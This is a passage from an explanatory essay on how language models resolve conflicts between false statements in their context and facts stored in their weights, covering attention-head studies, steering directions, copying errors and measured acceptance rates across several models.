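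The prompt's wording also matters. With the question format and unmodified heads, GPT-2 gave the true answer in just under half of cases. The original prompt repeats a sentence word for word, which gives an induction head a long exact match to continue. The 96% figure therefore partly measures how readily GPT-2 completes a repeated sentence, which is different from accepting a claim.

### Does one component decide?

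A head labelled a "memory head" or an "in-context head" can change roles when the prompt changes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found this in Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The study identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of a false capital when one sentence had asserted it. When a whole paragraph supported the false capital, removing two of these four heads reduced its probability. Removing one head raised the probability by 13 percentage points in the first case and lowered it by 17 in the second. A head reads whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so its effect can change with the prompt.

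The effects of changing several heads don't simply add up either. With a supporting paragraph, the true capital had a probability of 3%. Li and colleagues raised this to 12% by removing the most useful head, and to 24% by removing the top three. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14%, although removing each of those heads alone had raised the probability. Their method runs the model twice. It records the chosen heads' ordinary outputs on the first run and adds scaled copies of them on the second, so no head is measured after changes to the others have affected it.

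Specialised heads are also harder to find in newer models. When Dotsinski and colleagues tried to control Llama 3.1 8B through its most influential heads, the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. They couldn't tell whether the work is spread over more heads or their method had missed the important ones.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports that one direction in the activations of a single layer encodes, and can control, whether a model answers from the context or from prior knowledge. The researchers found this direction in models fine-tuned to obey an instruction specifying which source to use. It also worked as a control in versions of the model without this fine-tuning.

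This is compatible with heads changing roles, because many heads can write to the same direction, and different heads may do so for different prompts. The choice between context and weights could therefore have a simple representation even if no single head is responsible for it. However, the direction comes from a model trained to obey explicit instructions, so it may matter less when a prompt simply contains a false sentence.

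The heads that direct attention to relevant text also seem to be partly separate from those that copy it. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) found that in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 5 of the top 20 heads for directing attention were among the top 20 for copying. So a model with working induction heads could still fail to use a relevant sentence.

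### How newer models respond

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. In 17 of them, stored answers were more common for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the effect of frequency disappeared. The researchers suggest that these two models, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, may have learned even the rarer countries well, or that the paper's estimate of frequency doesn't match the training text. A simpler possibility is that frequency had hardly any room to make a difference, because with this wording the two models favoured the stored capital in only 0% and 2.1% of cases.

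Small changes in wording could reverse the result. Qwen3-14B's share of stored answers rose from 0% to 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question. A single prompt therefore can't show whether a model generally relies on context or memory. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 10 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

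A model may also copy a statement because it has no other answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, with no false statement present, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of any of the 500 books tested. When such a model repeats a false author, the context and the weights hardly conflict. The same is probably true of most statements about people as obscure as Marta.

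The most direct evidence on commercial models comes from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a single-author preprint. It used 450 questions, grouped by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. When one false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, with little difference between obscure and well-known subjects.

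The results changed when the model had to answer first and received the false sentence in a later message, as a new source that disagreed. A separate test on 100 questions showed the false sentence but told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of false answers:

| | After answering: obscure subjects | After answering: well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
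| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. Instructions therefore had a much larger effect than popularity. Gemini's results also show that a model that accepts nearly every correction by default can still resist one.

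The figures for obscure subjects need some care because, without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly, so a false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong. After the later message, DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, which helps explain its low rates there. Some of the false answers were also implausible, such as a director who had died decades before the series was made.

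Other properties of a fact matter besides its popularity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) discusses facts that change over time or are in dispute, for which the training text may contain conflicting answers. According to Jeripity Venkata, a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues found that a fact's changeability predicted resistance to the context better than its popularity did. In the 450 questions, which were mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film, popularity was the better predictor.

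### When copying itself goes wrong

Copying can produce an error even if the weights contain no competing answer, most simply when the model repeats a false statement from the context. This is more likely if the context repeats the statement. In the capitals test, Pythia-2.8B favoured the false capital in about 29% of cases after one false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues included the statement twice, every Pythia model they tested favoured the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. The second copy gives the model another place to copy from, but no new evidence. Two retrieved documents that contain the same mistake could have a similar effect.

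A model may even copy an answer from a sentence that negates it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to say that the capital of Poland is *not* London. This made little difference to the smallest Pythia model (160 million weights), but it reduced the preference for London by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-weight version. A head that only matches and copies tokens would promote London in either case, so other parts of the network must respond to "not".

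Some of their results don't fit a simple account of copying. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting about 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the preference for the false capital from 29% to 93%. The preference was only 41% when the unrelated text came first and the false statement came just before the question. This would not be expected from an induction circuit alone, since the extra text contains nothing relevant to match. In some other models, inserting the text had the opposite effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) studies how context influences predictions when there is no factual conflict, and links this influence to a set of "entrainment heads".

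A model can also err by copying a fact about the wrong person. Suppose an article says that Marta Veldrakis was born in Tartu and her brother Marek Veldrakis in Narva. Both share the surname tokens Vel, dra and kis, so the model has to use the first name to choose between the birthplaces.

A rough calculation shows how similar the two matches must be to make copying unreliable. Suppose a head splits a total of up to 12 logits between the two cities in proportion to the attention each receives. If Tartu's attention score is higher by 1, Tartu gets 73% of the attention and is about 250 times as likely as Narva. If its score is higher by only 0.2, Tartu gets 55% and is only about 3.3 times as likely, so a small disturbance could make Narva the more likely answer. Copying therefore usually works when names are similar, but its reliability falls quickly once their addresses are nearly the same.

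The binding experiments described earlier support this explanation, because models confused entries whose labels or positions were close together. But those experiments didn't vary the spelling of names, so they don't measure how often models confuse similar names like Marta and Marek.

Copying can also trap a model in a loop. Once a model has written the same sentence twice, the text contains an earlier match for every token of the next repetition, and each new copy adds more matches. If the model continues the copy with probability 0.98 at each token, it has a 67% chance of repeating a 20-token sentence in full. If more repetitions raise that probability to 0.999, the chance rises to 98%. A model that always selects the most likely token would leave the loop only when another token became more likely than the copied one.

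The jump after a second false statement shows that repetition can strengthen copying, though the researchers, not the model, wrote the repeated text in that experiment. Copy suppression works against loops, so a loop is likely to continue only when copying is stronger than suppression and anything else that favours a new sentence.

### Trusting the context

A model needs to use what the text says about people it has never encountered. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, tested how well nine models do this. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions, each with 12 questions, and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of questions correctly with the original texts and 92.3% with the invented versions. Accuracy fell for all nine models, but by no more than 5.3 percentage points overall.

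When a model failed a reasoning question about an invented version, it gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar details must therefore help in some less direct way than supplying the answer, perhaps by making the text easier to process. Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of replaced details for some models, whose accuracy was lowest when about half the details were invented and partly recovered when all were. An entirely unfamiliar text may therefore be easier than one that attaches invented facts to familiar people.

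But relying on the context makes a model only as accurate as its documents. Suppose the documents are right 90% of the time, and the model can recall 99% of famous facts but only 20% of obscure ones. Three possible policies then have these accuracies:

| Policy | Famous facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the document | 90% | 90% |
| Always use the weights | 99% | 20% |
| Use the weights only for famous facts | 99% | 90% |

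The last policy does best, but the model has to estimate how reliable its own memory is. Four of the five models that Jeripity Venkata tested clearly shifted toward this policy, resisting false statements more often when they were about well-known subjects.

Even this policy doesn't protect against a false document about Marta. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the false answer for the best-known subjects, but still gave it 11.8% of the time for the most obscure. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 39.4% and 76.5%. Ignoring the document wouldn't help much with Marta, because the model would then have to guess her birthplace, so the claim has to be checked against another source.
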